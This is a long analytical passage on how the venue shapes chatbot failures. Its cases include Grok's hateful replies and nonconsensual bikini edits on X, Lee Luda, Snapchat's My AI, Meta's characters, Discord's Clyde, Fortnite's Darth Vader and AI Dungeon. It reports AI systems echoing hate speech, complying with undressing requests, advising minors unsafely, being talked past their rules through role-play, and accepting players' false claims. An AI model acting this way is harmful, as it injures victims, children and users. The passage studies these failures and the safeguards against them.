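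On Wednesday, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to be manipulated, which placed much of the blame on users. In a longer statement late on Friday, xAI blamed its own engineering. iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes the company as tracing the fault to an update in the code that feeds the reply bot, not to the underlying language model. For 16 hours, the update brought back old code that made Grok susceptible to existing posts by X users, including posts with extremist views.

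xAI went on to identify the wording responsible, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. According to the statement in Willison (2025), engineers ran ablations, which means removing parts of the instructions one at a time to see which removal makes the problem disappear. They blamed three lines. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in its answer, and the last told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Together, xAI said, these lines led Grok to set aside its core values in order to be engaging, and to reinforce whatever leanings users had already brought to the thread, hate speech included. Grok gave priority to agreeing with earlier posts when it should have refused.

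An ordinary bigoted post could cause this, because Grok had instructions to match the post's tone. It took no specially written input, so it isn't quite a jailbreak or a prompt injection. The person who summoned Grok may not have written the bigoted post. The equivalent for Ladle would be if the developer told the chatbot to answer in the spirit of the discussion, and somebody then tagged it under a thread of people joking about poisoning their in-laws.

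This explanation comes from xAI, which had an interest in blaming discarded code rather than the model it sells. But it fits how the failure began and ended, and it shows how an instruction that is harmless in one venue can be dangerous in another. On X, anyone in the thread could set the tone that Grok was instructed to match, whereas in a private chat only the user could have done so.

The episode is weaker evidence about how much the number of attackers matters. Mei and colleagues date the opening of the public @grok feature to all users to early August 2025, a month after the episode, so the failure did not depend on universal access. The venue alone did not cause it either, since Grok had been answering on X for months and toxic replies were rare in Migliarini and colleagues' data. The audience stayed much the same, while the update sharply raised p, the chance that a given attempt would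 succeed. Those attempts were easy to make and instantly visible, so a bad update that might have gone unnoticed in a less crowded place became world news by that evening.

Being in public also helped xAI find the fault. In its first statement, quoted by CBS News, the company credited the millions of users on X with helping it identify problems quickly. xAI said that it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, but the account did not announce that it was removing them until early evening, Eastern time. xAI also said in the first statement that it had taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts, so either no filter had been checking for hate speech or the filter had not worked. Eight years earlier, Miller and colleagues had recommended checking a bot's messages before publication.

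### Grok's image edits, December 2025 to January 2026

The next failure was foreseeable. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technology behind non-consensual intimate images, cites a May 2025 story from the news site 404 Media headlined "Elon Musk's Grok AI Will 'Remove Her Clothes' In Public, On X". In August 2025, child-safety and civil-society groups wrote to xAI. One of the signatories, Tyler Johnston of the watchdog group The Midas Project, later said they had warned that xAI's image generator was "essentially a nudification tool waiting to be weaponized".

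On 29 December, according to the Independent's report on Newswav, X offered users a feature for altering real photographs. Two days later, Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) used data from an analytics company to count the images that the Grok account posted. The account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk shared his picture and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December, a fourteenfold increase. The editing feature had been available for only the last two of the earlier nine days, so Musk's publicity can't account for the whole increase.

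Users replied to strangers' photographs, tagged Grok and asked it to put the person in a bikini or in even less clothing. Reuters journalists reviewed the public requests made during ten minutes in the middle of the day on 2 January and found 102 such attempts, mostly aimed at young women (*Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos*, 2026). Grok complied fully in at least 21 cases and partly in seven more.

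People who used no trick succeeded at least one time in five, a rate high enough for a chatbot to fail in any venue. "Attack" is an awkward word for what these users did. Some meant to humiliate someone, but others were probably joining in what looked like a permitted game, which the platform's owner was also playing.

Deployment on X made this abuse more widespread and crueler. Reuters noted that programs that undress people in photographs had existed for years, but mostly on niche websites and Telegram channels, and they took some effort or money to use. On X, the instructions were visible in the post directly above each result, so everyone who saw a picture also learned how to make one. The photographs were also already on X. In the July episode, other people had posted the hostile text in the thread, whereas here the posts Grok took as input were innocent and the request was hostile.

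Grok's altered images appeared beneath the victim's own post. A musician in Rio de Janeiro told Reuters that she had posted a New Year's Eve picture of herself with her cat, saw people asking Grok to strip her to a bikini, and assumed it would refuse. Near-naked versions of the picture were soon circulating. When she protested on X, many copycats asked Grok for more explicit ones. A public feed makes the victim's distress visible to everyone, which may encourage trolls who want a reaction.

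Counting views would understate this harm. Half of the Grok replies that Mei and colleagues followed up had 20 or fewer views after 48 hours, and many of the edited pictures may have had as few. If the few people who see a picture include the victim's friends, colleagues or pupils, it hardly matters that millions of others never saw it.

X stood to gain from the traffic. Conger and colleagues report that on 6 January X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images. Musk replied to some of the posts with laughing emojis. According to TechSpot, X did say that it removed illegal material and suspended accounts, and that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. This treats the chatbot as a tool whose users are responsible for what it produces, although X's own account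 published the pictures.

### How many images there were

The best-known figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit that campaigns against online abuse. It estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 of children. CCDH extrapolated both numbers from a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January, which it classified with the help of an AI model. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* includes CCDH's table, which lists 12,995 sexualised images in the sample, or 65%, and an estimated total of 3,002,712. Conger and colleagues report that the sample contained 101 sexualised images of children.

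A random sample of 20,000 images is large enough to make the overall estimate precise, with a sampling error of only about 30,000 images either way at 95% confidence. The figure for children is much less certain, because each image in the sample stands for about 230 others. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports "at least" 23,000 such images, but that number is a central estimate, so the true count could be lower or higher.

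Classification errors could matter more than chance, especially for a rare category. The model was OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, according to Red Hot Cyber. If it wrongly classified one image in a thousand as showing sexualised children, and no person checked its decisions, 20 of the 101 would be errors. It could also have missed some, because age is hard to judge from a picture.

CCDH counted an image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. This definition covers the abuse, but it would also cover Musk's picture of himself and an adult's edit of their own holiday photograph. The three million figure is therefore not a count of people Grok undressed against their will, and nobody can work out that number from the images alone.

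Other researchers, with other definitions and dates, got results of the same order:

| Who counted | Images examined | Dates | What they looked for | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 20,000, at random | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | 41% |
| AI Forensics | 20,000 | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% |

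Conger and colleagues used two AI models, one to find women and one to identify sexual images, and checked a selection by hand. They describe their estimate of about 1.8 million images as conservative. The last row comes from *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the European research group AI Forensics. The report also found that 2% of the images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. CCDH's 101 images are 0.5% of its sample. The two percentages don't conflict, since Bouchaud's 2% includes 18-year-olds and nonsexual images.

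Hurried counts can become badly wrong as others repeat them. TechSpot reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh analysed a day of Grok's output and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive images an hour, but Indicator, a publication about online deception, gives 6,700 as the total for 24 hours. The hourly figure is much more likely, because CCDH's estimate works out at about 11,000 an hour. Deletion also makes counting harder. Most of the requests that Reuters tallied had disappeared from X within 90 minutes, so a count started the next day would have understated what users had seen.

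Even the lowest of these estimates far exceeds the output of earlier venues. Conger and colleagues compare Grok's output with that of Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums devoted to fake sexual images of real people, which hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. The comparison is loose because videos take more work to make than pictures, but on an average day of the surge Grok produced more than 43,000 sexualised images within hours.

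### What the restrictions changed

On 8 January (9 January according to the Independent), X first limited image-making through the Grok account to paying users. Conger and colleagues report that the number of images then fell significantly. DW reported that on 14 January X announced measures to stop the account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for paying users.

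AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) repeated the earlier measurement on 13 and 14 January and found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had dropped from about half to below 10%. A charge for access would explain a fall in the number of images, but it wouldn't by itself explain such a fall in the share unless the people who wanted bikini pictures were much less willing to pay than everyone else. AI Forensics concluded that X had added some safeguards, which would mean that p fell along with exposure. A change to which requests Grok would fulfill removed most of the problem, even though the venue was still X and the replies were still public.

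Conger and colleagues found that after the second change, Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The restrictions on public posts also didn't stop Grok's separate app and website from making more explicit images. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (June 2026) reported that such material was still available.

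There is little sign that anyone formally assessed the risk of putting an image editor in a public reply feed. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports under EU law mentioned or assessed Grok as a possible risk. The European Commission's investigation was still open in December 2026. Vergnolle also cites internal documents, reported by the Washington Post, suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. X did cover child sexual abuse material in its reports, and in one it described this as a "highly adversarial area" but rated the material's spread on the platform as a low risk.

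## Launches in messaging apps and group chats

A chatbot in a messaging app normally answers one person at a time, so a bad reply reaches far fewer people than it would on X. Companies sometimes base their standards on audience size. According to Snap's *Early Learnings from My AI and New Safety Enhancements*, the company requires moderation of anything Snapchat users broadcast, because broadcasts reach a large audience, and handles conversations between friends differently.

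Privacy also hides failures from outsiders. They learned about Lee Luda's failures mainly from screenshots, about My AI's from testers who posed as teenagers, and about Meta's lax rules from an internal document a journalist obtained.

### Lee Luda on Facebook Messenger

Scatter Lab, a start-up in Seoul, released the chatbot Lee Luda on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020. The company gave Luda the persona of a 20-year-old student who chatted like a friend. In *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics*, Oh quotes a Scatter Lab executive as saying that the main target audience was teenage girls and women in their twenties and thirties.

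Published counts of Luda's users range from 320,000 to 820,000, probably because they come from different dates. Choi, in *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection*, gives 320,000 for early January and reports that 85% of users were teenagers. Lee (2021), in *Controversial chatbot leaves lessons on AI use ethics*, gives more than 750,000 after three weeks, over 80% of them teenagers. Scatter Lab's chief executive, Kim Jong-youn, later put the total at 820,000. Choi also reports 70 million "conversations" by early January. That would be about 220 per user in roughly two weeks, so the figure almost certainly counts single messages or exchanges.

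The abuse started in private and spread through public forums. According to Oh, a post about sexualising Luda appeared on 30 December on Arca.live, a forum whose members are mostly men. Guides to getting sexual replies followed, with screenshots as proof that they worked. The forums gave attackers much of what a public feed would have, including an audience and prompts to copy. Scatter Lab had released Luda in a private venue but could not control where users shared the results.

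Cho, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating How Users Game and Display Conversation with Human-Like Agents*, studied 639 screenshots that users posted to another forum, DC Inside, in the first eight days of January. In about half, the user was not testing Luda at all, and in another 18% the user was trying out technical abilities such as its memory. The remaining third were more troublesome:

| What the user was trying to do | Share of screenshots |
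|---|---|
| Draw out opinions on controversial issues | 11% |
| "Tame" Luda or steer it into a sexual relationship | 10% |
| See how it reacted to hate speech or sexual harassment | 8% |
| Extract private information | 3% |

These are shares of the chats posted to the forum, not of Luda's users. People post chats they expect others to enjoy, which probably inflates the hostile share. But Cho and colleagues chose dates before trolls flooded the forum, which lowers it.

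Users could sometimes get offensive replies from Luda with little effort. When asked about lesbians, it said it hated them and found them creepy, and it called priority seats for pregnant women "disgusting". Cho and colleagues found that in some of the screenshots, Luda had brought up the controversial material itself, which astonished users who were not testing it.

The most likely explanation is how Luda produced its answers. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, an account of the Korean privacy regulator's decision, Luda chose its replies from a database of 100 million messages that women in their twenties had sent on KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging app. Kim also denied that Luda had repeated Tay's failure, saying in The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot ‘Luda’ will socialize in time* (2021) that Luda would not immediately learn from conversations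 with users. If so, a forum guide promising to "train" Luda probably affected only the chat where someone used it.

### What Scatter Lab had prepared for

Kim said he had expected the abuse because experience with earlier services had made it obvious that people would behave this way. He told 채 (*Lee Lu-da 2.0*, 2021) that Scatter Lab had piloted Luda with some 2,000 people for about six months. The company banned Luda from using biased and violent words it had picked out from the pilot conversations. The public launch brought in about 400 times as many people, and Kim conceded that the list of banned words was insufficient.

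The head of a Korean AI ethics association told Lee that Scatter Lab should have done enough simulations and beta tests before opening Luda to the public. But six months is already a long test, and extending it with the same testers might have added little. People can also get around a word list by asking for the same thing in other words. Cho and colleagues describe a user who drew a sexual response from Luda without any explicitly harassing language. The company would probably have learned more by inviting a few dozen members of the forums that later attacked Luda and paying them for every failure they found.

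Scatter Lab was still defending the service on 8 January. By then, users of its dating-advice app, Science of Love, were starting to realise that the company had built Luda from the private KakaoTalk messages they had submitted for analysis. Some reported that Luda was revealing real names and bank details. Scatter Lab announced the suspension on 11 January, according to DW's *'Deepfakes' rattle South Korea's tech culture* (2021), though other reports say it was the 12th, the day the privacy regulator opened its investigation.

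Oh attributes the suspension mainly to the privacy problem, and Scatter Lab had kept Luda running for 12 days after the first notorious forum post. The case is therefore better evidence that hostile users can organise quickly around a private chatbot than that they can force a chatbot offline.

Screenshots also made it hard to establish what had happened. Kim said that 19 of about 20 controversial screenshots were either manipulated or pixelated, which may be true. He also said that the company had strictly removed identifying details, but the regulator found that Scatter Lab had made no effort to delete or encrypt names, phone numbers and addresses in the 9.4 billion messages used for training. (Lee's figure of 100 billion is about ten times too high.) The company had also put 1,431 messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, revealing 22 names and 34 locations.

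The regulator ordered Scatter Lab to pay 103.3 million won, then a little over $90,000. Oh gives 133 million, which is probably an error, since the two parts of the penalty, 55.5 million and 47.8 million, add up to the lower figure. The case also concerned the data of more than 200,000 children under 14 across Luda and two older apps, whom the company had signed up without checking ages or asking parents. In June 2025 a Seoul court awarded up to 400,000 won each to people whose messages the company had used. Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* lists the judgment as under appeal.

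### Luda's return

Scatter Lab relaunched Luda on 27 October 2022 in its own app, Nutty. Lee reports in *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training* that the new version wrote its own sentences instead of reusing human ones. The company also added a model to detect abuse and penalties for abusive users. In a random sample from a three-week test, 99.56% of replies were safe, against a target of 99%. At that rate, 70 million replies would include about 300,000 unsafe ones. Scatter Lab changed the model, the safeguards and the platform at the same time, so the relaunch can't show how much leaving Messenger helped.

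To penalize hostile users, a company must be able to tell them from everyone else. In *RICoTA*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the text of 609 of the forum screenshots and asked it to identify each user's purpose. It agreed with the human annotators only 38% of the time and tended to mistake other purposes for testing. GPT-4 is several generations old, and today's models would presumably do better. But the annotators often disagreed with one another too, even though they could see the title of the user's forum post, which a company moderating private messages would not have.

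### My AI on Snapchat

Snap introduced its chatbot, My AI, in stages. On 27 February 2023 it offered My AI, which ran on OpenAI's technology, to Snapchat+ subscribers, who paid $3.99 a month. Snap warned in its launch announcement, *Say Hi to My AI* (2023), that the chatbot "can be tricked into saying just about anything" and apologised in advance. On 19 April it opened My AI to all users and pinned it above their conversations with friends (Fortune, 2023).

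Outside testers found serious failures in March, while My AI was still for subscribers only. Fast Company Middle East describes a Washington Post test in which My AI, after being told that the user was 15, gave advice on hiding the smell of alcohol and cannabis and on how to keep using Snapchat if the user's parents deleted the app. In another test, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, signed up as a 13-year-old girl. According to the post in the AI Incident Database, My AI told the user how to lie to her parents about a trip with a 31-year-old man and gave her advice about sex when it should have recognised abuse.

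The testers lied about who they were, but the reports don't describe any trick to get around the safety rules. They asked things that a real teenager might ask. These tests therefore provide a lot of evidence about vulnerable users, who could get a dangerous answer to an ordinary question, but little about adversarial ones.

Snap put more emphasis on adversarial users in its update that spring, saying it had learned about many possible misuses from people trying to trick the chatbot. It reported that only 0.01% of My AI's responses were "non-conforming", meaning that they used sexually explicit terms or referred to things such as violence, illegal drugs or hate speech. The most common examples were replies that repeated a user's inappropriate words. Friendly advice on hiding the smell of beer might not count under this definition, even if the chatbot had been told the user was a child.

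Mediaweek's *Snapchat reveals the future of AI powered chatbot My AI* quotes Snap's chief executive as saying that 99.5% of responses conformed to the company's guidelines. That implies a failure rate of 0.5%, 50 times the earlier figure. The two figures may rest on different definitions, but a reader who saw only one would get a very different idea of the risk depending on which it was.

Snap changed My AI to consider the birthdate on a user's account, even if the user never mentioned an age. The company added OpenAI's moderation tools and temporarily blocked people who misused the chatbot. It also planned to let parents see whether and how often their children used My AI, and it later let parents restrict access. Snap kept all messages to My AI unless users deleted them, so it could review the early chats even though other users could not see them.

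Common Sense Media's *My AI*, a later review by an American non-profit that rates products for families, found the fixes inadequate. Its testers, again using accounts that modelled minors, could easily reproduce failures like the earlier ones, and the bad answers were unlikely to trigger the safeguards. According to the review, 20% of Snapchat users were aged 13 to 17. People had paid for access to My AI in its first weeks, but the review notes that users later had to buy a subscription to opt out of it.

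A staged launch is usually a good way to limit exposure, and this one revealed failures before most users had access. But Snap opened My AI to everyone about five weeks after the tests, and paying subscribers were probably a poor sample of the teenagers who would get it next. The Utah Division of Consumer Protection alleged in its *Complaint and Jury Demand* (June 2025) that Snap had released My AI without proper testing. The complaint's main examples of bad advice come from the same March 2023 tests, so it adds little independent evidence about how the chatbot behaved. The UK's data regulator also investigated whether Snap had properly assessed My AI's risks.

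### Meta's assistants and characters

Meta offers its assistant, Meta AI, in WhatsApp, Instagram and Messenger, along with characters that have names and personalities. In August 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on an internal Meta document that set rules for what these chatbots could say. *Written Testimony of Omny Miranda Martone* (Martone, 2025), prepared for a congressional hearing on chatbots, cites the article, whose headline begins "Meta's AI Rules Have Let Bots Hold 'Sensual' Chats with Kids". Meta confirmed that the internal document was genuine and said it had removed the passages that allowed romantic conversation with children.

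Users could get such a conversation from these chatbots without attacking them. Meta's staff had written rules that allowed it, so a red team that checked replies against those rules would have passed it.

Private messaging makes this sort of mistake more dangerous for teenagers, who may return to the same character every day. Torney (2025) argued in testimony to the US Senate that AI companions exploit teenagers' need for validation by offering unlimited praise without the healthy challenges of real relationships. That harm would build over months, so a moderator checking single messages would probably miss it.

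Meta first responded by changing the chatbots' behavior. In late August 2025 it said it was training them not to talk with teenagers about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or romance, and it limited the characters that teenagers could use. In January 2026 it announced that teenagers would lose access to the characters until a new version was ready, but would keep access to Meta AI itself. The ban was to cover users who had given a teenager's birthdate and those whom Meta's software identified as likely teenagers. Removing an audience is a change of venue, and it works even when nobody knows how to make the model safe for that audience, provided that the age checks work.

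Snap found some of My AI's faults by reading stored conversations. Meta cannot do that with chats in the incognito mode it announced for WhatsApp in May 2026, so it has to rely more on tests before launch and on safeguards that run inside the private session.

### When several people share one chatbot

Discord hosts communities called servers, where members talk in shared channels. In March 2023 it added an OpenAI language model to its built-in bot, Clyde, and began offering it to some servers as an experiment. Members could use Clyde in front of everyone else in a channel. Within weeks, users had got it to explain how to make dangerous substances by framing the request as role-play, and their screenshots reached the press. Discord shut Clyde down at the start of December 2023. It had always described Clyde as experimental, so it may have had reasons other than abuse for shutting it down.

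Clyde shows that a shared channel can combine the problems of public and private venues. Members can see one another's attempts and improve on them, as on X, while outsiders may see nothing until somebody posts a screenshot. Reach also varies, from a server of five friends to one with hundreds of thousands of strangers.

In a shared channel, unlike a one-to-one chat, a language model may also have to decide which user's instructions to follow. The model typically receives the group conversation as a single run of text with a name attached to each message. Developers train models to give the system prompt priority over users, but that does not settle what to do when two users disagree.

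Suppose Priya adds Ladle to a group chat where 12 people are planning a wedding dinner, and tells it that the groom is allergic to nuts. Another guest jokingly tells it to forget the allergy. If Ladle follows the latest instruction, the joke could put the groom in hospital. If it obeys only Priya, the groom's sister can't add his sesame allergy. A better rule would let anyone add an allergy but only Priya remove one. To enforce it, Ladle would have to identify Priya by her account, since anyone can change a display name to "Priya".

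The guest in this example is not necessarily adversarial, and the groom, who is the person at risk, may never have written to Ladle. A hostile guest could do the same thing deliberately. That attack would be hard to classify as a jailbreak or a prompt injection, because the guest is both a legitimate user and, from Priya's point of view, a third party planting instructions in her assistant.

Limiting what the chatbot reads reduces the problem, but the chatbot can then miss information it needs. By default, WhatsApp and Telegram pass on only some of a group's messages, such as those that mention the chatbot. This gives a stranger fewer ways to reach it with hidden instructions, but if the groom's sister mentions the sesame allergy without tagging Ladle, Ladle won't receive her message.

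Adding an AI system to a group chat is riskier when the system can act as well as talk. In 2026 many people began running personal agents such as OpenClaw, an open-source program that can use its owner's files and accounts and takes instructions through apps including WhatsApp, Telegram and Discord. An owner who adds such an agent to a group may be giving everyone in it some access to those files and accounts. For example, if a friend asks when the owner is free next week, the agent has to read the owner's private calendar to answer. OpenClaw's security documentation assumes a single trusted operator and warns against sharing one agent among people who don't trust one another. A separate agent for the group, with no access to anyone's private accounts, would be much safer, but it couldn't check the owner's calendar.

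## Launches in games and live streams

A chatbot's failures can stay hidden for months in private chats but tend to surface within hours in games, because many players enjoy looking for ways to break a game and showing off what they find. They look for walls they can walk through and shops that buy items for more than they sell them, and they test an AI character's rules in the same way. The share of users trying to break the system is therefore probably higher in a game than in, say, a banking app, though most of these players mean no harm.

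Streamers have a further motive to make a character say something forbidden, because a good clip of it brings in viewers. Voice makes the clip better, since a famous villain swearing is immediately funny and the recording usually includes the player's friends laughing.

### Darth Vader in Fortnite

On 16 May 2025, Epic Games added an AI version of the Star Wars villain Darth Vader to its online shooting game Fortnite. According to the launch announcement, *This Will Be a Day Long Remembered*, players who defeated Vader in a match could recruit the character, and the whole squad could then take turns talking to it. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model generated the replies, and ElevenLabs software converted them to speech in the voice of James Earl Jones, who voiced Vader in the films. Jones had died the year before, and his family approved the project. About 10 million players engaged with the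 character while it was available, according to WN Hub.

PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader* (2025) reports that Vader went live at 7 am Eastern and that by 8:30 users of X were sharing a clip of it swearing. The streamer Loserfruit had sworn at Vader while asking what it ate, and Vader repeated the word while telling her off for vulgarity. About 40 minutes later, another user posted a clip in which Vader used a homophobic slur after a question about British slang for cigarettes. At 11:19 Epic announced that it had fixed the swearing.

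GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader* (2025) also quotes Epic as saying that it made the fix "within 30 minutes of this happening in-game". That fits the rest of the timeline if Epic announced the fix a couple of hours after making it. The fix would then have been in place by about 9 am, shortly before the slur clip appeared, which suggests that it stopped the swearing but not the slur, although the player may have recorded the slur earlier. Kotaku reported that players kept finding new ways around Vader's defences after Epic had patched out the expletives.

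### What Epic had prepared

Fortnite's AI Darth Vader used Gemini, which came with configurable safety settings. An Epic representative told Game File that the team had added system instructions and filters to block replies that broke Epic's rules or could harm players (*AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up*). Epic said staff and outside experts had tested these protections.

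Epic had foreseen the first failure. According to a Fortnite leaker cited by GamesRadar+, Vader's instructions included "never say or repeat any offensive word". Epic said publicly that Vader had used the slur in answer to the player's prompt "around 'carcinogens' in this context", as quoted in PinkNews' *Fortnite issues fix after players make AI-powered Darth Vader use homophobic slurs* (2025). In other words, the filter had let through a slur that also has an innocent meaning in Britain.

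Epic also tried to limit how many attempts each hostile user got. If a player repeatedly tried to make Vader break its rules, the character would leave the squad, and the player could not recruit it again in that session. This is sensible in a game where the player has to win a fight to get another try. But it also gave players the new goal of making Vader leave. Robots Over Dinosaurs' *After Fortnite's AI Darth Vader, nothing will be the same*, a commentary on the launch, describes people delightedly annoying the character until it quit.

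### What testing could have caught

Testers could probably have caught both of the first morning's failures. Swearing at the character is the first thing many players would try, and repeating users' bad language was already a common fault in Snapchat's My AI. Vader's replies were also text before they became speech, so a program could have checked them against a list of banned words. A word list works badly for a chatbot that has to discuss many subjects, but blocking a British word for cigarettes would hardly limit a Darth Vader character.

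Epic's testers may well have tried swearing and gotten acceptable replies from Vader, since a small test can easily miss a rare failure. A check on every reply would have helped more than extra testers.

Jokes that depend on sound are harder to stop. PC Gamer mentions an old prank in which someone tricks a victim into saying a name that looks innocent in writing but sounds obscene aloud. A filter that checks only text would miss it. Testers who listened to the audio could have found the general problem, and Epic could have checked how each reply would sound, but players constantly invent new puns.

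Other failures depend on current events. PinkNews reports on a clip in which Vader mentioned "a Diddy party", referring to allegations the rapper was then facing in court. A list of forbidden subjects written several months earlier might not have included those allegations. The only realistic way to test for jokes like this is to have a large number of players use the system.

Epic seems to have planned on that basis. "We do our best job on day one," Epic executive Saxs Persson told Peters in *A lot more AI characters are coming to Fortnite*, adding that being ready to fix problems fast was more important. This approach worked fairly well for Vader's language. Robots Over Dinosaurs reports that crude clips dwindled to a "faint trickle" after the patch.

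### When the character can hand things over

*Where Winds Meet*, a free role-playing game released internationally in November 2025, uses AI chatbots for some minor characters. A character may ask the player to hide some treasure, then become friendly and send occasional gifts in return. PCGamesN reported that players found ways to convince these characters that they had done the work when they hadn't, and GamesRadar+ counted two methods. GosuGamers reported in *Where Winds Meet players outsmart AI NPCs to easily get sidequest rewards* that the trick spread on Reddit within about a day, soon after the game's release.

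The harm was trivial, since players who cheated mostly just missed a side quest, but the design fault would be serious elsewhere. These characters could accept a player's claim that a task was complete, although the game's code can track whether someone has found a missing item. A developer can prevent this by letting the model write the conversation while ordinary code controls the reward. A shop whose chatbot could approve refunds would need the same separation.

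It's debatable whether these players were adversarial. Talking a guard into opening a gate is normal in a role-playing game, and some developers want players to try. Epic Games' *Bring NPCs to Life with AI-Powered Conversations* (2026), which introduces tools for people who build their own games inside Fortnite, gives the example of a player who must convince a character to let them into a tournament. That character has to be open to persuasion about the tournament but refuse to say a slur, even when the argument for it is equally good. A moderation system therefore can't treat persistence or trickery as a reliable sign of hostility.

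Epic introduced these tools more gradually than Vader. In April 2026 creators could experiment with AI characters but not publish them to players. 3DM's *《堡垒之夜》开始为NPC加入AI语音 即将推出对话功能* (2026), a report on a Chinese games site, gave 30 July as the planned date for the public release, with voices and personalities ready for 36 existing Fortnite characters. Epic's rules forbid creators to build romantic companions, characters that give medical or mental-health guidance, or characters designed to get around the content restrictions. The last ban addresses attacks by creators, which Vader never faced. Creators write a character's instructions, so they have much more control over it than players do.

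### AI Dungeon and its private stories

*AI Dungeon* is a text adventure in which the player types any action and a language model continues the story. Latitude, a small company in Utah, launched it in 2019 and began using OpenAI's GPT-3 the following year. Many players kept their stories private, so typically only the player saw a bad output, and the player had often requested it.

In the spring of 2021, a new monitoring system at OpenAI revealed that some players were using Latitude's game to write sexual stories about children, Wired reported that May. OpenAI asked Latitude to act immediately. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that some moderation decisions are difficult but this one was not. It was harder to settle who should enforce the limit. OpenAI could see what passed through its model and could cut off access, while Latitude dealt with the players and had promised them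 an adventure in which they could do anything. In practice, OpenAI set the limit and Latitude had to enforce it.

Latitude introduced a crude filter in late April, and players complained that mentioning an "8-year-old laptop" set it off. Latitude also said that its staff might read stories the filter had flagged, including unpublished ones. Players who had written nothing forbidden were angry that strangers might read their private fantasies, and some cancelled their subscriptions. Around the same time, a security researcher showed that a flaw in the game had exposed players' stories, which made the privacy worry more concrete.

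Even a much better filter would have wrongly flagged many stories. Suppose that 100 stories in every 100,000 break the rule, and that a filter catches 95% of them and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest. It would flag 95 forbidden stories and 999 permitted ones, so more than nine in ten of the stories that staff opened would be permitted. The share of false alarms rises as forbidden stories become rarer. Later in 2021 Latitude moved away from having staff read private stories and put more effort into stopping the model from continuing forbidden ones. With that approach, a false alarm interrupts a player's game but doesn't expose what they wrote.

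### Live streams

Everyone watching a live stream sees a bad output at the same moment. *Nothing, Forever*, an AI-generated parody of the sitcom *Seinfeld*, began running around the clock on the streaming site Twitch in December 2022. Twitch suspended it for 14 days on 6 February 2023, after its main character performed a stand-up routine with transphobic remarks.

The show's makers said that the OpenAI model that normally wrote the script had stopped working properly, The Verge and other outlets reported. To keep the show on air, they switched to an older, weaker model, wrongly believing that OpenAI's moderation system was checking the text. The fault was in the safeguards and the choice of model, not in any trick by viewers. The venue also contributed, because a show that never stops gives its makers a strong reason to use whatever model is available rather than air an hour of repeats,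 which would have been safer here.

Viewers had more influence over Neuro-sama, an AI character that plays games on Twitch and answers messages from its audience. Twitch suspended the channel for two weeks in January 2023 for hateful conduct, after clips circulated of the character making offensive remarks, including one that cast doubt on the Holocaust. Its creator said he would improve the filters. A delay of a few minutes would give a moderator time to cut such remarks. The delay would barely have affected *Nothing, Forever*, since its viewers were not in the conversation, but it would ruin Neuro-sama's stream, whose appeal is that the character answers viewers.

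### How much harm these failures did

Vader's swearing was embarrassing but did little damage by itself. Players in online games hear worse from one another, and most of those in the clips were trying to make the character swear. It was somewhat more serious because Fortnite's audience includes children. In a case about the game's privacy settings, a commissioner at the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, noted that adults and children play together in matches of up to 100 people who can talk to one another.

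Epic had restricted children's access to Vader. Disney, which owns Star Wars, said that players under 13, or under the age of digital consent in their country if that was higher, would need a parent's permission to talk to him. Teenagers above that age would not. A setting in Fortnite also can't block clips on other sites, where a ten-year-old could hear the slur without having talked to Vader. Age ratings don't help much, because raters can't review replies that a model hasn't generated yet. This is one reason some game stores have separate rules for live AI content.

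The most serious risk came from players who spoke to Vader in earnest. Robots Over Dinosaurs describes clips of Vader consoling people who had lost a loved one, and telling players that they were valued and should not kill themselves. Vader apparently did well in these conversations, and people share the clips because they are touching. A bad answer to a suicidal teenager might never become a clip, and Epic Games might not learn of it either, since the company kept no recordings or transcripts of conversations with Vader. For its newer AI characters, Epic receives a text log when a player reports a reply, and it has safeguards meant to direct players who mention self-harm to professional help. Reports work well for slurs, which players recognise, but badly for harmful advice, because a player who believes the advice is unlikely to report it.

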